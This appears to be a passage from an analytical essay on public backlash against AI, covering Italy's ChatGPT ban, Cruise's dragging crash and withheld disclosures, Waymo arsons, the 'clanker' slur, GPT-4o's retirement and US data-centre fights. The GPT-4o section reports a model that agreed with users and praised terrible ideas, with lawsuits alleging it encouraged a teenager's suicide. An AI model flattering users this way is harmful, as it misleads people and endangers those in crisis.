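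The two remaining conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had until 15 May to run a campaign in the Italian press and on radio, television and the internet, with content agreed in advance, telling people that it had probably collected their data. It had until 31 May to propose a system for verifying ages.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. Some of the changes were weak. New users had to enter a date of birth, but a child could enter a false one. For the campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought advertising space in two papers without agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected strongly.

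In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its worldwide revenue for 2023. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), only €320,000 of the fine, or 2%, was for failing to notify the Garante of the bug that started the inquiry, which had affected at most 440 people in Italy. Another €5.68 million, more than a third, was for the botched information campaign. The other €9 million was for training without an established legal basis, poor information and the lack of age checks. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and went to court.

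The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante then removed the decision from its website, which made it harder for the public to check the authority's reasoning. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision altogether.

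The judge ruled only on whether the Garante had been the right authority to decide the case, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU normally answers to the data protection authority of that country. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each country's authority could act on its own. In February 2024, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary. The Garante sent Ireland the breaches it regarded as continuing, including the false statements about real people, and kept those it regarded as finished. The judge ruled that it should have sent them all, because it had not yet made a final decision by the time OpenAI had an Irish base.

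*Establish, Then Escape?*, a European Law Blog critique of the judgment, objects that nobody may now be able to punish what OpenAI did in 2022 and 2023. Ireland's authority gets its power from OpenAI's Irish base, which did not exist at the time. The critique points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company under investigation by a dozen European authorities, could escape all of them by opening an office in one country just before the first fine. It also accuses the judge of ignoring the difference between finished and continuing breaches. This is unfair, because she explained that companies need to know which authority is in charge before anyone argues over what kind of breach they committed. But she left a serious gap by not explaining how Ireland could punish conduct from before the base existed.

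There is little sign that public anger caused the Garante's 2023 block on ChatGPT, although it came ten days after an embarrassing bug and amid worldwide excitement about the chatbot. In February, before the bug, the Garante had issued a similar order against Replika, a much less famous companion chatbot. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, criticised the ChatGPT order as excessive. Many Italians evaded it with tools for getting around internet blocks, according to the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, who also found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, dropped for about two days and then recovered.

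The Garante had its own evidence, much of it available to anyone who read OpenAI's website or asked ChatGPT about a real person. This was evidence of unlawful data processing, which the Garante is responsible for preventing, rather than of injuries. The weakest part of its case was the claim that the situation was an emergency. ChatGPT had been online for four months, and apart from the bug nothing had become worse that week. An ordinary procedure would have let OpenAI respond before the Garante issued an order. In the Garante's favour, OpenAI made changes within a month of the order that it had not made in the previous four months.

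Fame only partly explains why the Garante chose ChatGPT. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, stayed online in Italy. Bing was less famous, but it also had not had ChatGPT's bug, and the Garante would have had much less power to act alone against Microsoft, which already had a European base in Ireland. ChatGPT's fame mattered mainly at the start, when journalists reported a fault they might have ignored in an obscure product.

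### California's suspension of Cruise

A much worse incident that autumn involved a car from Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors. What the car did after the crash and what Cruise told officials justified punishing the company, but the crash itself did not.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against a red light when she paused in front of a Nissan. Its driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. Police concluded that the Nissan's driver was most at fault.

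The Cruise car stopped and then started moving again with the woman underneath. Its software had tracked her correctly until the collision, but then classified it as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mapping error kept the software from detecting this. The car drove about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 miles an hour, and seriously injured her. It could have driven as far as 100 feet, and stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the software classified the difference in wheel speeds as a sensor fault.

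Cruise later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with officials. Notes on the firm's report by the programmer Dan Luu include an hour-by-hour account. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a press statement that blamed the Nissan and did not mention the dragging, which its staff said they did not yet know about. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues that the car had driven on after the impact. By 6:00 a.m. more than a hundred employees were in a meeting where this was discussed. At 6:45 a.m. the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his head of communications decided to leave the statement unchanged and not to show journalists the full video.

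That day Cruise staff met officials from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. In each meeting they played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, which they planned to show without describing its contents. A bad internet connection made the picture freeze or go black at important moments, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they were missing. That afternoon San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the same video without technical trouble, noticed the dragging and asked about it. Cruise's written report to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, and neither did another report eight days later, written by a paralegal whom nobody had told about it.

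The California DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test cars without a driver, but let the company continue testing with a person at the wheel. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds. Three concern danger to the public: the cars were unsafe, testing them was an unreasonable risk, and the risk called for immediate action. The fourth is that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

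The first collision was a poor reason to suspend Cruise's permit. Cruise's engineering consultants said it happened because the Nissan threw the woman into the Cruise car's path. Philip Koopman, an independent driverless-car safety expert, has argued that a careful driver would have slowed down after seeing a pedestrian in trouble in the next lane. Even if he is right, the Nissan's driver was much more to blame.

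The dragging alone justified taking the cars off the road until Cruise fixed them, because every car in the fleet could have done the same to the next person trapped underneath. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet, but Vogt and another executive refused, and the cars kept running with the same flaw for three more weeks. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

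The missing information was a separate reason for suspending Cruise, and it justified a longer suspension. Regulators rely heavily on companies to report what their cars do. After Cruise left out the worst part of a serious accident, the DMV could hardly accept its word that the problem was solved.

How deliberate this was remains disputed. Quinn Emanuel, in findings that Cruise published, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. But Cruise had paid for the investigation, and the lawyers interviewed no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

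Many San Franciscans were already hostile to driverless taxis. That summer activists had disabled cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and the fire chief had complained about cars blocking her crews. Waymo ran similar cars in the same city, and activists put cones on them too, but it kept operating. The DMV suspended only the company whose car had dragged somebody and whose staff had not told the agency about it. This is good evidence that the dragging and the failure to disclose it mattered more than public anger, although the anger may have made the DMV act sooner.

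Public hostility affected how Cruise behaved. Early news reports gave the impression that its car had caused the accident, and the company's leaders became obsessed with correcting them. One executive wrote to another that night, "we are under siege". The press was indeed blaming Cruise for what the Nissan had done, but in their eagerness to correct this, the leaders did not mention their own car's part, and they drew a good deal of justified blame as a result. Vogt resigned in November, nine other managers left in December, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. After the Uber crash in Tempe, only the safety driver had faced charges, but the Cruise car had no safety driver who could be blamed.

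### The burning of Waymo cars

On 10 February 2024, crowds were celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown when an empty Waymo car drove in among them and stopped. Somebody jumped on the bonnet and broke the windscreen. Others covered the car in graffiti and threw a firework inside, starting a fire that destroyed it. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors later charged a teenager. On 8 June 2025, people burned five Waymo cars in central Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Waymo then temporarily stopped serving the area.

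Commentators offered several explanations for the attacks, including surveillance. A Waymo car of that generation has 29 cameras, and police sometimes obtain the recordings. Two months before the Los Angeles fires, the city's police had published a Waymo video in an appeal for witnesses to a hit-and-run. Protesters who feared that immigration officers would identify them had good reason to dislike the cameras. This makes the explanation plausible for Los Angeles, but it does not show that the people who lit the fires were thinking about surveillance. The explanation is even weaker for the Chinatown crowd, because many of them were filming the attack themselves.

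Others saw the fires as revenge for lost jobs, though no reports connected those in either city with taxi or delivery drivers or their unions. Drivers have reason to worry about driverless cars, and their unions have campaigned against them. But the holiday crowd in Chinatown bore little resemblance to the croppers of 1812, who broke the machines that did their own work.

Opportunity is the explanation with the best evidence. Waymo's software stops the car when people stand in front of it, so a few people can trap one. There is no driver to injure or to fight back, and people know that a rich company will pay for the damage. Crowds also burned things long before driverless cars existed. In 2012, San Franciscans celebrating a baseball championship set fire to a city bus. In Los Angeles, some people threw rental scooters at the police and onto burning cars, probably because the scooters were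 at hand. Waymo said it didn't think anyone had singled out its vehicles. The company had an interest in saying so, but its statement fits the rest of the evidence. The evidence against this explanation consists of unconfirmed accounts that protesters ordered cars through Waymo's app to burn them.

The frustration theory of scapegoating fits the attacks on driverless cars in Los Angeles better than concerns about surveillance or jobs do. The protesters were angry at the immigration authorities, and the slogans people painted on the cars were mostly about immigration officers. Those officers were armed, and an empty car was easier to attack, much as Dollard would have predicted.

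Physical reach therefore explains more about these fires than the other three features do. The cars have no persona, and Google's parent company was not especially hated that month. The cars were visible, but Waymo was by then giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week across its cities, nearly all without trouble, so seeing the cars every day did not make most people want to burn them.

In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a San Francisco corner shop and was well known in the neighbourhood. Shortly afterwards a group vandalised a Waymo in Los Angeles, though it is not clear that the cat's death was the reason. Human drivers kill many cats, and the public seldom learns the details. KitKat had a name and photographs, so people could respond to the story without the car having a persona. A San Francisco politician responded by proposing that local voters decide whether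 to allow driverless cars, which is ordinary political opposition. The accident is weak evidence about the cars' safety, but a vote would also cover matters that safety figures leave out, such as who gets to use the streets.

### "Clanker"

In the summer of 2025, many people began calling robots and chatbots "clankers". The word comes from science fiction. William Tenn used it for film robots in a 1958 article, and from 2005 soldiers in *Star Wars* games and series shouted it at enemy robots. On TikTok, people filmed themselves abusing delivery robots or acting out scenes from a future in which robots want to marry into the family. US Senator Ruben Gallego promised that nobody would have to talk to a clanker against their will when he promoted a bill on call centres, which would make companies tell callers when they are talking to a machine and offer them a human instead.

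The insult applies to anything that runs on AI, not just one chatbot. In that respect it resembles prejudice as Allport described it, though people disagree about whether the resemblance matters.

The case for treating this mockery as harmless is that it has no victim. The news site Axios drew on the work of the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg to argue that "clanker" is derogatory but not a slur, because a slur helps to keep a group of people in a lower position. By this argument, shouting "clanker" at a delivery robot only insults a machine, which has no position to lose.

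On a second view, the word expresses displaced anger at companies. Many of the complaints behind it concern corporate decisions, such as putting robots on crowded pavements or replacing telephone staff with software. In a survey by the research firm Gartner at the end of 2023, 64% of customers said they would rather companies did not use AI in customer service. An angry customer can shout at the chatbot but not at the executive who chose to use it. Whether this is scapegoating depends on whether the speaker also holds the company responsible. Gallego did, because he used the word to get support for rules that would bind companies, much like the English students who chanted about "the algorithm". Someone who only kicks a delivery robot makes no demand of its owner.

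The third view is that people are rehearsing prejudice against other people. The linguist Adam Aleksic described "clanker" as an evolution of racial slurs that works by treating robots as a race. Many of the jokes copy discrimination against Black Americans, with robots sent to the back of the bus or refused service, and are funny only to viewers who recognise the reference. On this view, the robot is an excuse for people to say things in public that they otherwise could not.

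The second and third views can both be true, of different speakers. The dispute between the first and third depends on whether the habit carries over to human targets, and there is very little evidence on that. Allport thought that hostile talk was the mildest way of acting on a prejudice and that many people never go beyond it, but he was writing about talk directed at human groups. To find out whether the habit carries over, researchers would have to follow people who make such jokes and people who don't, and measure how each group later treats human minorities. Judging the racist jokes doesn't require such a study, because Black viewers can hear them whether or not anyone's behaviour changes.

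Hostility toward AI has already spread to people who love chatbots. In a study of online hostility to robots, Julia Rosén and colleagues found that fear of human-robot romance was a common theme. By late 2025, internet users had coined crude insults for people with AI companions, and there were forums dedicated to mocking them.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Many of those people were attached to GPT-4o, one of the models that ran ChatGPT. It had a warm, chatty style and tended to agree with whatever users said. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after users complained that the model praised even terrible ideas.

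On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users were furious, including some who had built their work around GPT-4o and others who described the loss as the death of a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it again.

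This hostility was unusual because people directed it at a developer in defence of an AI system. They also knew whom to blame, since OpenAI had made the decision alone and announced it under its own name.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back earlier because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Since then, it had given newer models more personality and let users adjust how friendly they sounded. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. There were petitions and angry posts, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

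The 0.1% figure includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o after August, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher. ChatGPT also had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. The figure is a fair argument that most customers would not notice the change, but it does not measure how much the others would lose. The fifteen days' notice may also have been too short.

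OpenAI was entitled to retire GPT-4o, and safety was a stronger reason to do so than usage. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. Other families sued later. OpenAI denies responsibility, and no court had decided the claims when it retired the model. But a chatbot that agrees with everyone is a risk to people in a crisis, and that agreeableness was a large part of what GPT-4o's admirers loved. Their affection was good evidence that the model mattered to them but not that it was safe, just as a crowd's anger is poor evidence that a driverless car is dangerous.

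OpenAI did not make that argument in its announcement, but wrote about usage, warmth and customisation and acknowledged that users would find the loss frustrating. Users who suspected that the real reason was safety or legal risk had nothing to check. If they were right and OpenAI had said so, they might still have objected, but to the actual reason for the decision.

OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o differed mostly in procedure. In August, the company gave no notice, no reasons specific to the model and no substitute that the model's admirers accepted. By February it had provided all three to some extent, and far fewer people were using the model. It is impossible to tell which of these changes allowed the second retirement to last. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o only from its own app, and outside developers could still use it through the company's paid programming interface.

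## Data centres, elections and violence, 2025 to summer 2026

Data centres are a physical target for anger about AI. These warehouses full of computers run chatbots, and they use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water for cooling. AI companies rushed to build more of them in 2025 and 2026, and Americans fought the projects in town halls, courts and elections. In April 2026 somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had approved a data centre, and a few days later a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

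### More use, but no less worry

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the results, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), alongside the share of adults who use ChatGPT, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

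| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Pew changed its ChatGPT question in 2026, so the last increase in that column is approximate. Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and fewer than one adult in five had tried it. Since then the share who use it has more than doubled, and concern has barely changed.

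People who use AI tend to think better of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 54% of adults who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and income. But people who like AI presumably use it more, so the gap doesn't prove that using AI improves people's opinion of it. If using it had that effect, national concern should have fallen as use spread.

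Young adults stand out for their use of AI, but familiarity has not stopped their concern from growing. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026, while among older people the rise mostly stopped in 2023. Worry about jobs is a likely reason. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next two decades rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

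But concern differs from hostility, and few polls measure anything close to anger or contempt. The closest is an NBC News (2026) poll that asked 1,000 registered voters, between 27 February and 3 March, to rate their feelings toward a list of people and institutions. Of these voters, 26% felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. Dylan Patel, who runs an AI consulting firm, said on a podcast that AI was less popular than Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint. In the NBC poll, AI's net rating was slightly lower than ICE's (−20 against −18), but the difference was well within the margin of error. However, 47% of voters felt very negative about ICE, while only 22% felt very negative about AI, less than half of those who viewed AI negatively.

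Americans are also unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question. In 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. The American backlash is therefore a poor guide to what people elsewhere think of AI.

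### Opposition to a data centre nearby

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant nearby. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

Other pollsters found very different levels of support and opposition. In a May poll by Milltown Partners, a communications firm, 34% of registered voters said they would oppose a data centre near their home and 38% said they would support one. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* notes that the firm advises leading AI companies. That is a reason for caution, but differences in the samples and questions may matter more. In the Annenberg poll, for example, a quarter of respondents chose a neutral answer,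 which lowers the figures for both support and opposition.

The options a poll offers also affect how radical people seem. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a poll of 2,202 registered voters in July. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 14% said communities should support data centres, 29% wanted to limit them, and 42% thought they brought benefits but needed stricter rules. When voters had to choose between clear rules and a moratorium, 57% preferred the rules. But when Milltown asked its respondents directly about a moratorium, 49% supported one and only 16% opposed it. Politicians could honestly cite these polls for opposite conclusions about what voters want.

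The best evidence that public opinion changed comes from Annenberg, which asked the same question twice. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, and support fell from 21% to 14%. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

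### Whether data centres stand in for AI

Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at a firm that tracks data centre protests, said of many opponents, "What they oppose is AI" (Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*). He thinks people who have no data centre nearby see stopping construction as a way to stop the technology.

Milltown found that only 8% of opponents know of a data centre near their home. Supporters of this idea often cite that figure, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Bove, 8% of all respondents knew of one, so opponents were no less likely than anyone else to know of one nearby. Many people also live near a data centre without knowing it. Pew calculated that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. People who fight a planned data centre also can't be living beside it yet, and Pew found that two-thirds of planned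 centres are in rural areas, while 87% of existing ones are in urban areas.

Pew also found that living near a data centre makes little difference to what people think of data centres, which is a better argument for Vila's view. If noise and traffic were the main problem, neighbours should be angrier than everyone else. Milltown's respondents also had a complaint unrelated to location. When asked about reasons to oppose data centres, 59% cited the belief that the gains from AI would go to companies rather than to people like them.

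In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centres consume, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the few remaining reasons concerned AI itself.

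The views of heavy AI users are even stronger evidence against the idea that data centres are a substitute target for hostility to AI. Heavy users are much less gloomy about the technology than people who never use it, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. If people opposed data centres mainly because they disliked AI, that gap should be far wider.

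Views of AI held steady in the Annenberg surveys, but Vila's side can reasonably reply that opposition to data centres could grow without dislike of AI growing, because people may have found somewhere to express a dislike they already had. Anyone can turn up at a zoning meeting, while the public has no vote on whether OpenAI trains its next model. This could explain why the protests spread so quickly to places without a data centre, but it doesn't explain the heavy users. Concrete grievances probably account for most of the opposition, while dislike of AI helps turn local disputes into a national cause.

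People who want to stop AI, and not just a data centre near their homes, also have a reason to target data centres. AI companies need them, so blocking one puts pressure on the companies, much as breaking a hosier's frames put pressure on the hosier.

### How well founded the complaints are

Rising electricity bills were the most common complaint in Milltown's survey, cited by 67% of voters. New demand can push bills up or down. A power grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer who pays a fair share of them leaves less for everyone else to pay. But if demand grows faster than companies can build power stations, the price of electricity rises for all customers.

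Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. But in PJM, the electricity market that covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, scarce supply pushed prices up. Power companies there pay generators in advance to be available, and the market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for the year beginning June 2025 to existing and expected data centres. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis which found that wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in some areas with data centres, but adds that in most of the country storm damage and the utilities' own investments probably matter more. People in New Jersey therefore have good grounds for blaming data centres for higher bills, but in states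 with spare generating capacity the cause may be something else, such as storm damage.

The complaint about water is also local. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. Generating their electricity used much more. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents of a dry town are right to ask how much water a proposed data centre would use, and they need an estimate for their own town rather than a national figure.

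Noise and air pollution affect fewer people but can be worse for them. Cooling fans run day and night. Chandler, the Arizona suburb where people had thrown rocks at Waymo's vans, restricted new data centres in 2022 after years of complaints about a constant hum. In Mississippi, the civil rights group NAACP sued Elon Musk's xAI, alleging that it ran gas turbines for a data centre without the required air permit. Neighbours could still object to the exhaust even if the court ruled for xAI.

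Secrecy makes these complaints harder to settle, because residents can't check a company's promises about water or power without the figures. The city of The Dalles went to court to stop a newspaper from seeing how much water Google used, and gave up only after about a year. In a July 2026 poll by ARI (2026), 80% of voters said large technology companies had too much power over communities when negotiating about data centres. ARI wants more regulation and wrote the question, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

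### The council election in Festus

Festus is a city of about 12,000 people half an hour south of St. Louis, Missouri. CRG, a developer owned by the construction company Clayco, wanted to build a $6 billion data centre there on 360 acres. According to Thubron, in *Missouri town ousts half of its city council*, the mayor, Sam Richards, expected the project to bring in $1.3 billion in taxes and other payments over 25 years. That is $52 million a year, or more than $4,000 per resident, although the county and other local bodies would have shared it. Richards also said the developer would not ask for a property tax reduction.

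Residents began organising in the autumn of 2025. One of them, Erica Carter, had never heard of a data centre before her first meeting in November. She told KCUR that she had not wanted to get involved but changed her mind after she watched Clayco's chief executive present the project and didn't believe him (*Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news*, 2026). In early March, Richards called the opponents a vocal minority.

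On 30 March 2026, hundreds of people filled a school gym to ask the city council of Festus, Missouri, to reject a data centre project. More than two dozen spoke, all against it, but the council approved it by 6 votes to 2. Four of the eight council members were up for re-election eight days later, and all four lost. None got more than 35% of the vote, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*. *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal* (Tomich, 2026) attributes the result partly to a surge in turnout.

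One of the four, Brian Wehner, had voted against the data centre on 30 March, but KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026) reports that he had joined the rest of the council in approving earlier steps. Voters may have thought he changed his mind too late, and they may also have been punishing the whole council for its behaviour. Dan Moore, one of the winners, said that the project itself, a lack of transparency and a feeling of being ignored had all contributed. Opponents often quoted messages in which city officials had called them "uneducated".

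Two days after the election, a residents' group and four property owners sued to cancel the rezoning of the land and the city's contract with CRG (KBIA, 2026). They allege that the council broke open meetings law, and their lawsuit includes messages in which officials discussed the project months before its details became public.

The council relied on the project's benefits for its legitimacy, which Scharpf calls output legitimacy, but it lost over procedure. This fits Schmidt's warning about secretive procedure but does not prove it, because nobody knows whether Festus would have accepted the same data centre after an open negotiation.

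Voters replaced half of the council, but this did not stop the project because they could not undo a contract the old council had signed. *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project* (Carbery) reported that CRG had not applied for any permits by mid-June. In August the mayor said he would not put a moratorium to the council "at this time" (Carbery, *Festus mayor has no plans to place data center project moratorium*). The judge in the lawsuit scheduled a hearing for 10 December.

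Voters in Independence, Missouri, also removed council members who had supported tax breaks for a data centre. On the day of the Festus election, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Oracle and OpenAI were building a $15 billion campus, passed a referendum to restrict future projects. By August the governors of New York and Texas had paused approvals for large data centres. Votes and pauses like these are ordinary forms of backlash, and most of the people involved never threatened anybody.

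### How many projects opponents have stopped

Most news reports take their figures on blocked projects from Data Center Watch, where Vila works. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a consulting firm that monitors activists, officials and social media so that clients can judge the political risk to their projects. The firm's staff therefore know the subject well, but its business depends on clients who think the risk is serious.

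The value of blocked or delayed data center projects has grown quickly. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones over about two years up to early 2025. For 2025 as a whole, the firm counted at least 48 such projects worth $156 billion. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

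"Blocked or delayed" can describe anything from a cancelled project to one that may open a few months late. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, counted 20 projects cancelled because of local opposition in the same three months. The two organisations use different methods, so one count can't simply be subtracted from the other, but the comparison suggests that most of the 75 were only delayed. Even a blocked project can reappear somewhere else. When a one-year moratorium in St. Charles ended CRG's previous proposal, the company still had its plan for nearby Festus.

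Another problem with the dollar values is that they add up planned spending, and developers sometimes announce projects that they never manage to finance or connect to the grid. Opposition may therefore be credited with stopping projects that would have failed anyway. The count has risen enough that opponents have almost certainly become more effective, but $130 billion is not a measure of what they cost the AI industry.

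### The attacks of April 2026

In early April, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently approved a $500 million data centre. He found a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" under his doormat, and an obscene one two days later. The notes make the motive fairly clear, but not who fired the shots or whether that person belonged to any group.

A few days after the shooting, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and made threats at OpenAI's headquarters, according to a federal complaint described by Mint. His part in the attack and his reasons for it remain allegations until a court rules on them. The threats at the headquarters, if he made them, suggest that he was hostile to OpenAI as well as to Altman personally. They don't show whether he objected to job losses, the risk of human extinction or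 something else, so it is unclear whose warnings might have influenced him.

Gibson had voted for the data centre, so his constituents could fairly blame him for it. Altman runs a company that builds AI systems, so he is answerable for some of what they do. Neither man was a scapegoat in the sense of someone unconnected to the grievance. Their responsibility does not justify attacking their homes, just as the croppers' sound case against shearing frames did not excuse the murder of a mill owner.

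Two attacks in a month are too few to show a trend. Threats against American politicians were also rising long before data centres became an issue. The US Capitol Police investigated 3,939 threats and other worrying statements against members of Congress, their families and staff in 2017, and 9,474 in 2024. The totals exclude town councillors and don't show how many threats concerned AI. To find out whether data centres have made local politics more dangerous, researchers would have to compare threats to councillors in similar towns with and without a proposed data centre.

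The opinion polls don't help much either, because they measure worry and opposition rather than attitudes to violence. Someone can strongly oppose a data centre and still be horrified by shots fired at a councilman's door, so it would be unfair to count 48% of the country as sympathisers.

### The dispute over who caused the backlash

By May 2026 people in the AI industry were blaming others for public hostility toward AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed "doomers" who spread worst-case scenarios, lingering anger at social media companies, and negative news coverage. He argued that constantly talking about AI in terms of fear would produce fear. At a conference in Washington, another executive complained of "cave people" who oppose all development. President Trump accused communities opposed to data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans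 oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

Some evidence supports Lehane. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, reading articles that warned of catastrophe gave people a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The jump in Pew's figures between 2022 and 2023 also coincided with a wave of public warnings about extinction, but ChatGPT arrived in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the jump the warnings caused.

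General views of AI are a poor explanation for what changed in 2026, because they stayed the same while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points. Gallup's respondents talked about water and energy far more than about AI. In Festus, people were annoyed about a secret negotiation, and their annoyance did not depend on beliefs about superintelligence.

Even where warnings did increase fear, the path model judges them by the reasons for giving them. Someone who sincerely believes that AI could kill people, and can explain why, has a good reason to say so. Altman, the head of OpenAI, would presumably agree, since in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners deserve blame if they exaggerate what they know, but not for repeating a warning he had endorsed.

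Lehane's complaint about campaigners therefore goes beyond the facts as an explanation of the fight over data centres, and it benefits his employer. To that extent it is scapegoating, though he did not blame campaigners for everything. He also said that OpenAI was working on energy costs and children's safety, and that the industry had to make its case better. Events in Festus reflect rather well on the press, since the most damaging material there was what officials themselves had written.

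Critics of the AI industry blame public hostility on its conduct and its predictions. The complaint about conduct is mostly fair. Companies choose where to build, how much to disclose and whether to pay for the power stations they need, so they can and should prevent much of the harm. OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to cover the energy costs of their data centres, which suggests the complaint has some merit.

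The predictions are harder to judge. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. If he believed it, he was right to say it, just as campaigners are right to warn of extinction, and critics who praise their candour can't consistently condemn his. But his company is helping to build the systems he warned about, so he has more to answer for than a campaigner who only warns.

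Blaming AI companies can also be scapegoating. A utility that raised its rates to repair storm damage would benefit if customers blamed a nearby data centre instead. A governor who had approved a data centre's tax breaks could likewise deflect blame by denouncing the company that accepted them. Executives have also attributed large job cuts to AI. Some of these claims may be true, but a manager who hired too many people in 2021 has an incentive to blame technology, and doing so gives the public another reason to fear AI. Such a manager is making the same kind of excuse as Johnson did when he blamed a "mutant algorithm", and the AI industry can fairly object to it.

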